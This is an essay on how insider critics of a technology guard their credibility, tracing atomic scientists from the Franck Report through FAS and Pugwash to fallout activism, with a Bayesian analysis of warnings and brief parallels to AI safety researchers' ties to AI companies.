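# How insider critics of a technology keep their credibility apart from its industry: nuclear-era scientists and AI safety researchers

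## What does a critic from inside a technology need in order to be believed?

An insider critic criticises a technology using knowledge gained by building it, working for its makers or having privileged access to them. The physicists who built the atomic bomb and then argued over how governments should control it were insider critics. So are many researchers who now warn about artificial intelligence (AI) from inside the companies that develop it, or from organisations that depend on those companies for information. Few people outside such programmes know enough to judge the dangers. But listeners also have reason to wonder whose purposes the critic serves, because the critic's knowledge came through a job, grant or security clearance.

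In an American dispute over radiation from nuclear power plants, ties to the government helped the credibility of two critics but hurt that of a scientist who debated another critic. In the fall of 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argued that if everyone in the United States received the dose that federal rules permitted, 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which wrote those rules, also funded their laboratory, so they too, in effect, worked for the government. Walker and Wellock (2010) write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that this position as insiders gave their claims special credibility. In the same period Victor Bond, a radiation expert at Brookhaven National Laboratory, debated a vocal critic of the AEC. A college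 student who had listened said that Bond sounded good, "but we can't believe him. He works for the government."

Gofman and Tamplin attacked the AEC, which paid for their work, while Bond faced one of the agency's opponents. That difference doesn't settle who was right. Most authorities on radiation protection thought the risk was far smaller than Gofman and Tamplin did, and the AEC objected that the whole nation could not possibly receive the dose that applied at a plant's boundary fence.

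### Competence and honesty

Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes a speaker. It depends on whether the audience thinks the speaker is competent enough to know the truth and honest enough to tell it. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) trace this distinction from Aristotle, who asked for practical intelligence, virtue and good will in a speaker, to the Yale psychologists of the 1950s, who wrote of "expertness and trustworthiness". Their own questionnaire splits honesty into integrity and benevolence. But when 237 people rated a fictitious science blogger, the scores for integrity and benevolence correlated more closely with each other (0.63) than either did with expertise (0.51 and 0.37), so treating the two as one judgment loses fairly little.

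People rate scientists higher on competence than on honesty. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that 78% thought scientists qualified to do high-impact research, while 57% thought most scientists honest. Only 11% thought most were dishonest, and 31% chose the midpoint of the scale. Respondents rated scientists as a class, without reference to a particular employer or cause, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would treat a critic on a company's payroll. But they do show that people can consider scientists qualified without being convinced they are honest, and an insider critic starts from roughly that position.

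### Conflict of interest, bias and suspicion

People who doubt a critic's honesty often allege a conflict of interest. The most careful work on that idea comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the people who test and prescribe their drugs. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2009) distinguishes primary interests, the purposes a professional activity ought to serve, such as sound research and patients' welfare, from secondary interests, such as income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that, judging by past experience, creates a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. Wanting money or a promotion is wrong only when it outweighs the purpose of the work. Rules concentrate on money because regulators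 can count it, but Thompson does not think it corrupts more than other secondary interests do.

On this definition, a conflict of interest is a fact about a person's situation, and it exists whether or not it biases their judgment. Thompson thinks the common reply that money would never sway the person misses the point, because outsiders cannot see motives, investigating them would be intrusive, and decision makers do not always know their own. The other common reply, that people should judge the results and ignore the finances, is not much better. Most people who depend on a result cannot check it, and those who can may finish after the damage is done. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* adds that many professional decisions are close calls, and that their acceptance may depend on whether others trust the person who made them. Warnings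 about harm a technology has not yet done seem especially dependent on this trust, since nobody can yet check them against what happened.

A perceived conflict is a tie that makes an audience doubt a judgment, whether or not the tie changed it. Thompson dislikes the phrase because contrasting "perceived" with "actual" conflicts suggests that a conflict isn't real until somebody gives in to it, and because it lets the suspicions of uninformed people count as charges. Those are good reasons to avoid the phrase when writing rules for a hospital, but a critic also needs people to listen to her, and an unfounded doubt can stop them just as surely as a sound one.

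### What a warning is worth

A small calculation shows how such doubts do their work. Suppose a listener gives some danger a 10% chance of being real, and a speaker then warns of it. The listener thinks this speaker would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and with probability 0.1 if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

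P(real, given the warning) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

The warning raises the listener's estimate from 10% to about 47%. If the speaker would have warned either way, the two probabilities are equal and the estimate stays at 10%, however well the speaker puts the case. Only the ratio between the probabilities matters, and it is 8 to 1 for the speaker who warns selectively and 1 to 1 for the speaker who always warns.

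A critic's competence and honesty both affect how much more often they warn when a danger is real than when it is imaginary. Someone who cannot tell the difference will warn about equally often in both cases, and so will an expert who profits from alarm. A listener can therefore learn almost nothing from either person's warnings.

A critic's ties to a technology's makers matter because they change these numbers. In the table, the figures for speakers who may gain or lose by warning are invented, chosen only to show the direction of the effect.

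| The speaker, as the listener sees them | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's belief after a warning | Listener's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject, gains nothing by warning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2% |
| Knows the subject, may gain by warning | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% | 4% |
| Knows the subject, stands to lose by warning | 0.4 | 0.01 | 82% | 6% |
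| Warns whatever the facts | 1 | 1 | 10% | (never silent) |

Gofman and Tamplin looked to many people like speakers who stood to lose by giving a warning. People in that position keep quiet more often but rarely raise a false alarm, so their warnings carry great weight and their silence is less reassuring. By contrast, a listener who expects a government scientist like Bond to reassure the public whether or not the plants are safe will learn nothing from his reassurance, even without thinking him a liar or a fool.

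The 82% figure assumes that fear of the employer is the only thing influencing the insider, and opponents will attack that assumption. A grudge, a political cause or a book contract would push the 0.01 back up. If it rose to 0.1, the listener's confidence after hearing the warning would be about 31%.

Listeners judge a warning by their estimates of how the critic behaves, which can differ from her real behavior and therefore from how much belief the warning deserves. A critic who sells her shares in a company removes a reason to shade her judgment, but the sale won't help her credibility if nobody hears of it. A prominent declaration of independence can raise the audience's confidence without changing the critic's actual incentives.

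### Five ties

Independence means not depending on the criticised party for money, employment, access, publication or social ties. A critic can be independent in any one of these ways but not the others.

Money here means grants, contracts, fees and donations. The National Academies judge the risk by the size of a payment relative to what people in the field usually earn, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the recipient has. They consider a consulting fee riskier when it goes to a researcher personally than when it goes to a department under institutional oversight. They also cite research suggesting that small gifts can influence people without their noticing, so a small sum may still pose a risk.

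Employment and equity constrain a critic more. A salary stops if the employer ends the job. Unlike a salary, shares rise and fall in value with the company's fortunes, and a former employee who keeps them still has a financial stake in the company.

Access is the right to see a developer's unpublished systems, data, documents or staff, and it need not involve payment. It is the awkward one of the five because much of a critic's competence comes from it. Giving up access, unlike refusing a company's money, leaves a critic knowing less about each new system. But a company that can withdraw access has a hold over any critic who needs it.

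Publication rights determine what the public gets to read. A company has editorial control if it can approve, change or block what a critic or evaluator publishes. Redaction, the removal of information at the request of the party that supplied it, is a narrower power. A company can use either power even when the critic or evaluator has judged honestly. In the table's terms, a veto over publication makes the public less likely to hear of a real danger, so silence is less reassuring.

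Social ties are friendships, marriages, past working relationships and membership of the same intellectual circle. Thompson counts favours to friends and colleagues among the secondary interests, but conflict-of-interest rules mostly don't cover them because nobody can quantify them. A tenured professor who reviews a company's system might take no money from the company and publish whatever she likes, but still depend on it for access and have trained half of its safety team.

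### Science, advocacy and the line between them

Critics can also try to change how an audience classifies them. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) used the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to distinguish their work from other activities through flattering contrasts. He found that scientists do this to extend their authority into other people's territory, shut out rivals, and protect themselves from outside control and blame. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, anatomists expelled phrenologists, who read character from bumps on the skull, partly by arguing that religious and political ambitions had corrupted the phrenologists' judgment. The phrenologist George Combe replied that the experts had already announced their contempt and could not judge him fairly. Each side accused the other of what we would now call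 a conflict of interest. Gieryn's modern case is a 1982 National Academy of Sciences panel that opposed government controls on the circulation of research. The panel described university science as basic knowledge, remote from weapons, when arguing against secrecy, but as essential to technology when hinting at the need for more funding.

Saying "I speak as a scientist and not as an advocate" is also boundary work. The statement may be accurate, but the speaker draws the distinction for a purpose, and drawing it does not remove any of the five ties.

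### The institutions and the two charges

The nuclear critics' story begins with the American-led Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946 with British and Canadian help. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. In 1946 Congress created the AEC to run the nation's atomic programme and gave the government a virtual monopoly on the technology, so Americans had few other places to learn about it. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and left the AEC to continue the weapons programme, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards.

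The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which critics called a conflict of interest, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its successor in regulation. By the National Academies' definitions it was closer to a conflict of obligation, because the law made both tasks official duties, but it raised the same doubts. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby said he worried that unnecessary regulation would kill the new industry at birth. The next year a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, and the AEC granted a construction permit despite the reservations of its own advisory panel of reactor experts. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC gradually damaged its credibility on safety by giving priority to weapons and promotion. Both were staff historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has some interest in looking better than a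 discredited predecessor, but they also credit the AEC with twenty years of conscientious regulation and call some of its critics one-sided and inaccurate.

One of those critics compared the arrangement to letting a fox guard the henhouse. President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC on October 11, 1974, and its two successors opened on January 19, 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the two duties in different agencies. Their reasons differed. President Richard Nixon had asked Congress for a separate agency during the energy crisis of 1973–74, presumably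 to get plants licensed faster.

In AI, private companies hold much of the position that the AEC once held. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable models and employ safety staff to study how the models could do harm and how to prevent it. Outside evaluators test the models or review the companies' safety claims, but they need a company's permission to see anything it has not released. Philanthropic foundations fund much of the outside work, and their donors can have ties of their own.

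Insider critics in both fields face opposite charges of disloyalty to the programme and of serving the industry or the military. *Disrupting Science* (Moore, 2007), a history of American scientists' protests against military ties between 1945 and 1975, describes versions of both. More than half of the people the federal government investigated between 1947 and 1954 were scientists. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the physicist Edward Condon went through repeated public investigations. Loyalty committees failed to find either man guilty of security breaches, but their reputations suffered. By the late 1960s, researchers faced the opposite charge. Protesters, many of them scientists, heckled prominent researchers at meetings and held those who took military money as responsible for the war in Vietnam as the generals who directed it. These targets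 were mostly defenders of military research, but a critic who kept a post inside the programme could expect some of the same suspicion.

An AI company's employee who speaks out can likewise be accused of betraying colleagues or helping a competitor. If she stays in the job, she can be accused of advertising, since warning that a system could threaten the world also implies that it is powerful enough to be worth buying. She can also be accused of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve an industry or its largest firms, if she asks for rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

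The charges of disloyalty and of serving the industry are opposites, but both are reasons to raise the same number in the calculation, the chance that the critic would warn even if there were no danger. A disloyal critic would do so out of grievance or politics, and an agent of the industry would do so because alarm is good for business. The obvious defence against one charge can make the other more plausible. A critic who stays in her job and speaks well of the programme's aims looks less disloyal but more like the industry's agent. One who resigns and sells her shares looks less like its agent, but she may now seem hostile to the industry, and she no longer sees what it is building.

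## How did the scientists who built the bomb set themselves apart from the weapons programme?

Most of the scientists who first warned about the atomic bomb were working in the programme that was building it. On June 11, 1945, five weeks before the first test explosion, seven of them at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago finished a secret report arguing against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. The Army paid for their work, classified what they knew and controlled who could read what they wrote.

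On June 1, the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017, *The Franck Report*). The physicist Arthur Compton brought the news to the laboratory, and his colleague James Franck formed a committee in response. Its members included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of its report.

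In their report, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts. They thought other nations might need three or four years to catch up. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.) A surprise attack, they argued, would make it hard for anyone to trust a later American proposal to ban the weapon, so they suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They thought that even people who considered international control hopeless had reason to wait, because the first explosion would start an arms race and the United States would gain by starting it later.

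The scientists also had to explain why anyone should listen to physicists about war and diplomacy. They wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy", but that events had made them a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger when the rest of mankind did not. Despite this disclaimer, nearly all of the report is about policy. They asked to be heard because of what they knew, which is a narrower claim than expertise in policy and harder to dispute.

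Manhattan Project officials inked out parts of every copy of the Franck Report. Franck and his colleagues had called the bomb a million times more destructive than the rocket bomb, and a censor changed "million" to "thousand". Where they had written that the decision should not rest with "military tacticians alone", the censor substituted a milder phrase about tactics. The censor also deleted one full sentence. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, an undergraduate thesis that draws heavily on histories by Alice Kimball Smith and Jessica Wang, finds that the report had little effect. Franck's committee had about as much access as a critic could want but no right to publish, and the public learned of such objections only after the bombs had fallen.

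### The laboratory associations and the two bills

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations. For two months they kept quiet in public at the War Department's request. At Los Alamos, more than five hundred people usually came to the weekly general meeting. The association there sent technical questions to committees of specialists to keep technical findings apart from opinions. Its members told the public that an adequate defence against atomic bombs was unlikely, repeating the conclusion of people who had come from a radar laboratory.

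The scientists broke their silence over a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on October 3, 1945. The War Department had written the bill, which would have put atomic research under a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, who could be a military officer but didn't have to be. Anyone who broke a security rule could go to prison for ten years, and anyone who passed on information with intent to endanger American interests could go for thirty.

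Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the four scientists who had advised the Interim Committee, endorsed the bill in a telegram on October 11, calling it the fruit of "well-informed and experienced consideration". The telegram offended many of their junior colleagues. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist, wrote to a colleague that he believed "these worthy men were duped". The movement therefore set itself apart from its own scientific leaders as well as from the Army. According to Drueding, how far it did so varied with the scientists' wartime experience. Chicago and Oak Ridge had restricted discussion between groups of scientists, and the associations there distrusted everything military. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had let cleared scientists talk freely with one another, and they were slower to oppose a bill he supported.

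By October 31 delegates from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It soon merged with a partner open to all scientists and engineers and became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS says it wanted from the beginning to win a law ensuring civilian control of atomic energy and to educate the public. According to Briggle's *Federation of American Scientists*, the movement had roughly 3,000 members, and about 90% of Manhattan Project scientists supported the federation's mission. The members were mostly young laboratory workers. Of the 23 delegates at the federation's Washington office that November, only six were 35 or older.

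Compton thought that scientists who wanted to comment on politics should do so "in their capacity as citizens". The activists mostly ignored him. On October 23 sixty opponents of the May-Johnson bill sent Congress a telegram identifying themselves as scientists, educators and civic leaders. Two hundred supporters of the bill in California, including Oppenheimer, signed an open letter as "private citizens". The opponents needed the authority of having built the bomb, while the supporters could rely on official advisers who already agreed with them. Drueding points out that Compton and Oppenheimer saw nothing improper in their own policy advice, which the government had invited.

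Protests from the scientists' groups helped reopen the House hearings, which the committee had closed after a single day. In November the Truman administration began to withdraw its support for the bill, and by December opposition in the Senate was so strong that the bill wasn't discussed there. The scientists then backed a bill by Senator Brian McMahon for a full-time civilian commission. McMahon's special committee on atomic energy called scientists as its main witnesses, and the associations tutored the senators in nuclear physics.

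This favourable hearing lasted until February 16, 1946, when news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring with information about the bomb. Congress then received far fewer letters supporting the McMahon bill. General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, blamed "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" for recent leaks. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with access to all the commission's business. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to see the Army chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, who favoured limiting the military's role. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness persuaded Vandenberg to accept a weaker board.

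President Truman signed the McMahon Act on August 1, 1946. It created the AEC, which put civilians in charge of atomic energy, but it also allowed the death penalty for deliberate leaks and gave the FBI wide powers. It is hard to say how much of the victory belonged to the scientists, because Truman had publicly backed a civilian commission in January and they needed a famous general to rescue the bill at the worst moment. But within weeks they had turned an obscure question of administration into a public fight, against the War Department and most of the scientists whom officials usually consulted. They could do that because nobody seriously doubted their expertise and because they were resisting their own employer.

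### Education, lobbying and tax

Under American tax law, donors could deduct gifts to an educational body but not to a lobby. The scientists therefore ran several organisations at once, and had to separate education from lobbying more strictly than they wanted to.

| Body | Who paid | Who belonged | Work for the weapons programme | Education or lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAS and the local associations, 1945 | Dues, donations, dinners, book sales | Scientists and engineers | Many members still did it | Both, openly |
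| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, December 1945 | Readers and the Emergency Committee | Founded by the Chicago association | Its founders had done it | Articles for scientists and the public, with editorials for the movement's goals |
| National Committee on Atomic Information, November 1945 | Pamphlet sales and the Emergency Committee | Unions, churches, women's groups and other civic bodies, with FAS | Few of the lay members had any link to it | Education only |
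| Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, 1946 | Public donations | A dozen or fewer prominent scientists | Most had done it, though Einstein had not | Raised money for education only |

The National Committee on Atomic Information gave the scientists a way to reach people who would not have read a physicist's memorandum. *National Committee on Atomic Information Records* (Kerwin, 2012) lists among its cooperating organisations both big union federations, the Federal Council of Churches, the League of Women Voters and the National Council of Jewish Women. These organisations sent out speakers and newsletters through their own networks. By June 1946 the committee had sold 30,000 copies of a leaflet called *Education for Survival*. A churchgoer or union member who distrusted scientists might still listen to her own organisation, which had no stake in a laboratory.

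Money for this work came largely through Albert Einstein, whose name had more drawing power than any other scientist's. In the spring of 1946 the committee's director, Daniel Melcher, and a New York fundraiser, Harold Oram, visited him in Princeton, and he agreed to chair an Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. Its first appeal brought in nearly $100,000. In November the members met in Princeton and asked for $1 million more. They saw no hope of controlling the bomb "except through the aroused understanding and insistence of the peoples of the world" (quoted in Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021).

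Little of this money could help FAS. The federation had spent $23,368 between January and August 1946, and by September it owed $10,000. The Emergency Committee could not pay the debt without endangering its own tax exemption, so members' last-minute donations kept the federation going. Some FAS leaders wanted the federation to apply for an exemption too. The local associations refused, because FAS would then have had to stop lobbying for particular laws and present both sides of everything it taught. They set up another educational body instead, with $13,600 from the Emergency Committee.

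The messages overlapped even though the accounts were separate. *Education for Survival* endorsed no bill, but it told readers to let their congressmen know that they expected them to rid the world of war and its weapons. One Emergency Committee flier listed six points "accepted by all atomic scientists". Drueding counts only the first three as technical: that bombs were cheap and growing more destructive, that no defence existed and that other nations would learn the secret. The sixth was that only international control and an end to war could solve the problem. The flier gave readers no way to tell which points were technical and which were political.

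Hostile reviewers noticed that the scientists were going beyond their expertise. Elmer Davis, who had run the government's wartime information office, reviewed the movement's book *One World or None*, which sold nearly 100,000 copies. He found its contributors convincing on their own field but thought they showed a "terrifying unawareness of politics". Davis offered no plan of his own for controlling the bomb, but the scientists had invited the criticism by claiming the same authority on a world agreement as on the physics of a chain reaction.

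This arrangement also left the lay coalition dependent on a few famous men. By the spring of 1948, talks on international control at the United Nations were deadlocked, and the Emergency Committee's members could no longer agree on what to ask for. Only eight of the twelve signed a mild statement of continued faith in the United Nations. Oram, who had a list of 15,000 donors, advised that nobody could raise money without a clear point of view. Fundraising stopped in June, and the National Committee on Atomic Information closed the same year. The Emergency Committee had set aside the last of its money for the *Bulletin*, which survived. Rabinowitch edited it for more than twenty years.

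### When the government withdrew its trust

Most scientists in FAS could stay close to secret work only while the government considered them loyal, so opponents could easily attack them by questioning their loyalty. In July 1946 Representative J. Parnell Thomas made the scientists at Oak Ridge sound treasonous by telling Congress, accurately, that they supported world government, opposed Army supervision and admitted to writing to people abroad.

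The movement's leaders began to police themselves. Drueding, citing Jessica Wang's reading of FBI files, reports that two FAS officials told the Attorney General in late July that they feared Communists were taking over. Their names are blacked out in the file, but Wang believes they were William Higginbotham, the federation's chairman, and Joseph Rush. Two days later the executive committee of the National Committee on Atomic Information fired Melcher, saying it wanted a bigger name. Thirteen of his fourteen staff resigned. The scientists may have hoped to look more trustworthy to officials, but they lost the people who handled their communication with the public.

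Edward Condon directed the National Bureau of Standards and had helped McMahon's committee. On March 1, 1948, a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee publicly called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Its evidence was mostly innuendo. It noted that the AEC had not yet cleared him, a delay caused by a backlog, and that he knew a man whom a confessed spy had accused of spying. Harvard's physics department, the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science defended him, and the AEC granted his clearance in July. The House committee never withdrew the charge. Condon left government for a job in industry that again required a clearance, and eventually moved to a university.

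Scientists with fewer friends were less able to defend themselves. The computer pioneer John Mauchly lost his clearance in January 1950 because somebody claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, a policy Congress had made law more than three years earlier.

Officials also treated ordinary disagreement as disloyalty. Willard Libby, the AEC commissioner who had worried about over-regulating nuclear power, read the federation's newsletter and noticed that it opposed the government on several atomic energy questions. He asked whether the Attorney General had considered listing the federation as subversive, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI*. An FBI official drafting a reply noted that the bureau had investigated the federation and had not found it to be dominated by Communists. The Navy had sent one of its scientists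 to join the San Francisco chapter and report on it.

Oppenheimer had kept his distance from all this, preferring to influence policy through official committees. In May 1947 he told Higginbotham that the federation's members should stop being "prophets of doom" and remember that they were "intellectuals and not politicians". Despite his caution, the AEC suspended his clearance in December 1953 over his old Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A board that heard the case in the spring of 1954 judged him a loyal citizen but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and the commission agreed.

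Briggle thinks the judgment weakened scientists' political influence generally by damaging their reputation for trustworthiness and independence. A clearance gives a critic access to secrets and is also a public sign that the government trusts the holder. Oppenheimer kept his knowledge of physics after the decision, but he lost access to new developments, and anyone who disliked his advice could now cite an official finding against him. Wang's history and the FBI files suggest that lesser-known scientists had learned this lesson years earlier from hundreds of less publicized cases.

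### Refusing the work

The Society for Social Responsibility in Science, founded in 1949, tried to break more completely with the weapons programme. Victor Paschkis, an engineer at Columbia University, organised it at the urging of the pacifist leader A. J. Muste. Its members, some of them Quakers, refused professional work they considered destructive, and some turned down military funding. While FAS had asked the public to listen to scientists because they understood the bomb, Paschkis's group asked scientists to see themselves as ordinary people with a moral choice to make about their work.

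It would have been hard to accuse the society's members of serving the weapons programme. They gave up money and prospects when most research funds came from the Department of Defense, and an insincere person would have had little reason to do the same. Yet Moore finds that the society never became much more than a forum where members discussed their decisions and supported one another. It rarely acted as a group, and other scientists' organisations soon overshadowed it. Its members had refused weapons work as a matter of conscience, but Congress and the newspapers wanted to know what the weapons could do and what the government should do about them. A society built on private decisions had less to offer on those questions.

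FAS took fifty years to adopt anything similar. In July 1995, it called for the first time on scientists everywhere to stop working on new nuclear weapons (Federation of American Scientists, 1995). The appeal followed a letter from Hans Bethe, who had worked at Los Alamos and sat on the Emergency Committee. Seaborg, one of the seven in Franck's group, endorsed it. The Cold War was over by then, and most of the wartime scientists who signed had little left to lose by doing so.

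### Pugwash and Cyrus Eaton's money

Joseph Rotblat had left the programme much earlier. A Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, he quit at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its effort to build a bomb. By his later account, he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He suffered for leaving, and security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, but his departure could hardly influence people who didn't know the reason for it. He got credit for it only later, when he told the story as an established critic of nuclear weapons.

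After Stalin's death in 1953, Rotblat and Rabinowitch began planning a conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Rotblat represented the British Atomic Scientists Association and Rabinowitch represented FAS. By 1955 they had an agenda but had not yet held a meeting. In *The early days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, Rotblat credits the philosopher Bertrand Russell with starting the movement. Russell's 1955 manifesto with Einstein called on scientists to assemble, and in July 1957 twenty-two of them, including some from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

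Pugwash's organisers answered the charge of serving one government by including scientists from several. The Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959) had Russell in the chair, with three British, two American and three Soviet members. Participants did not have to leave weapons work, and the movement never issued an appeal like the one FAS made in 1995, so scientists who still had influence with their governments could attend. This was an advantage over the Society for Social Responsibility in Science for getting ideas to governments, but it also left outsiders wondering whether the Soviet scientists were free to disagree with theirs.

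Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist born in Pugwash, paid for the first meeting and two more in Canada, and for a substantial part of a fourth in Austria in 1958. He wanted to bring in people from outside science and make the meetings part of his own wider programme of conferences. He was also an outspoken advocate of friendlier relations with Moscow, and in 1960 he accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize. By then he had become an awkward patron for scientists whom opponents already called dupes.

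The organisers stopped accepting Eaton's help in stages. For the conference at Baden, Austria, in September 1959, they found other donors and took only secretarial help from him. For the next one, in Moscow, they declined that too, according to their statement in a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. In October 1960 Rabinowitch and two American colleagues, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, published a letter in the *Bulletin*. According to *Patronage Impossible*, a history of Eaton's relations with the Pugwash scientists, they wrote that he had neither started the conferences nor had any say in their content, that he could attend future ones only as a guest, and that they would accept no more of his money.

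The announcement was prudent, but it was also boundary work by people with a reputation to protect. The organisers' official history likewise describes Eaton as only paying bills and arranging travel, though he had pressed for much more. The break did little to satisfy their critics in the Senate. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *The Pugwash Conferences* (1961) presented a staff investigation of the meetings. That June, according to BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's papers, Senator Thomas Dodd said on television that the Soviet scientists were tools of an international conspiracy and that the Americans who met them "were deceived and misled". The subcommittee staff's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) reviewed Soviet attempts to influence the conferences.

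Dodd objected to the Soviet participants, and the organisers could not drop them as they had dropped Eaton, because the conferences were meant to bring the two sides together. A less suspect source of funds could ease doubts about a funder's influence, but it could not satisfy people who thought that talking to the other side was itself a kind of disloyalty. Pugwash lasted among those who didn't share that view, and in 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat.

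### Decline and revival

FAS shrank through the 1950s and 1960s. By 1969 it had an annual budget of roughly $7,000, a mostly volunteer staff and only two of its some thirty local chapters. It also became more careful about what it claimed. In May 1948 four members of its educational offshoot proposed sorting every public statement into scientific facts, disputed matters and individual opinions. By 1954 the newsletter's masthead warned readers not to attribute its contents to FAS as official policy unless it specifically said so (Federation of American Scientists, *A-E Bill Recommitted*, 1954). These were sensible ways to separate evidence from opinion and would have improved the 1946 flier, but they came too late to win back the audience the movement had lost.

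Historians disagree about why it lost that audience. Alice Kimball Smith, who had lived at Los Alamos as the wife of one of its scientists, published the standard history, *A Peril and a Hope*, in 1965. She writes that some scientists, discouraged by the deadlock at the United Nations, went back to their laboratories, while others became government advisers and could "to a large extent" set policy from within. She credits FAS with helping to protect civil liberties in the 1950s by defending its own profession. Wang, who had FBI files that Smith lacked, puts far more weight on investigations and on the purge of Melcher and others. Moore similarly writes that the security programmes of 1947 quickly discouraged political activity, and that within two years the postwar groups had either collapsed or become nominally apolitical.

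The dates partly support each side. Support in Congress fell in February 1946, within days of the spy scare and well before the United Nations talks failed, which fits Wang's account. The Emergency Committee ran out of money in 1948 mainly because its members disagreed, and their disagreement had more to do with the failed talks. Smith's confidence in the advisers seems least justified, since the most prominent of them lost his clearance in 1954 after giving advice that the government didn't want.

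Staying inside the programme gave the atomic scientists their greatest influence, but that influence was limited to one law and lasted less than a year. Their public following held up until about 1948. Pugwash had less effect on American opinion but kept a channel open between scientists in hostile countries for decades, which the Federation of American Scientists could not have done alone. The pacifists of 1949 mostly influenced each other. None of these groups kept official trust for long while opposing official policy. The Committee for Nuclear Information, founded in St. Louis in 1958, tried to avoid taking any policy position.

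FAS recovered under Jeremy Stone, a mathematician who had been a child during the Manhattan Project. He became president in 1970 and for five years was its only employee. He disbanded the chapters and rebuilt the membership through a monthly newsletter, and membership grew by 450% between 1970 and 1974. By the mid-1980s, Briggle writes, the federation relied more on journalists, policy analysts and professional staff than on famous scientists. By 2004 it had a $3 million budget, of which members' dues made up $125,000, or about 4%. Private foundations gave roughly two-thirds of the total, and government grants the other third.

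## Does informing the public without taking sides protect a scientist's credibility?

In the late 1950s, some scientists tried two ways of warning Americans about radioactive fallout from bomb tests. In May 1957, Barry Commoner, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped the chemist Linus Pauling write a petition demanding an end to testing. So did Commoner's colleague Edward Condon, a physicist whom a House subcommittee had attacked in 1948. The following spring, Commoner and Condon helped lead the new Committee for Nuclear Information, whose members agreed to supply facts about fallout and leave the policy to the public.

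Many of the figures on fallout came from the AEC, which was also exploding the bombs. In 1953 it began a secret study, Project Sunshine, with Willard Libby, then a chemist at the University of Chicago. *Collecting data on a global scale* (de Chadarevian, 2024) reports that the project collected infants' bones from India, Japan, South Africa and South America, mostly without the parents' knowledge or on the pretext of testing for natural radium. The researchers were looking for strontium-90, which nuclear explosions produce. The body stores it in bone as it does calcium, and half of it decays in about 29 years. After an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a wide area of the Pacific in 1954, the AEC felt it had to start releasing its data, but Libby kept playing down the danger in public.

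### Pauling's petition

Pauling, who had won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, wrote *An Appeal by Scientists to the Governments and People of the World* (1957) with help from Commoner and Condon. The appeal mixed scientific claims with political ones. The signers stated that every added amount of radiation damages human health and that testing would increase the number of "seriously defective children". They also judged that a treaty was feasible while only three countries had the bomb, and urged governments to agree on one at once. Like Franck's group in 1945, they said they were speaking because they knew the danger, but they left out that group's disclaimer about policy.

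More than 2,000 American scientists signed Pauling's petition within ten days. President Eisenhower complained of "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence", according to the National Library of Medicine. In January 1958 Pauling presented 9,235 signatures from around the world to the United Nations, and the total later reached 11,021.

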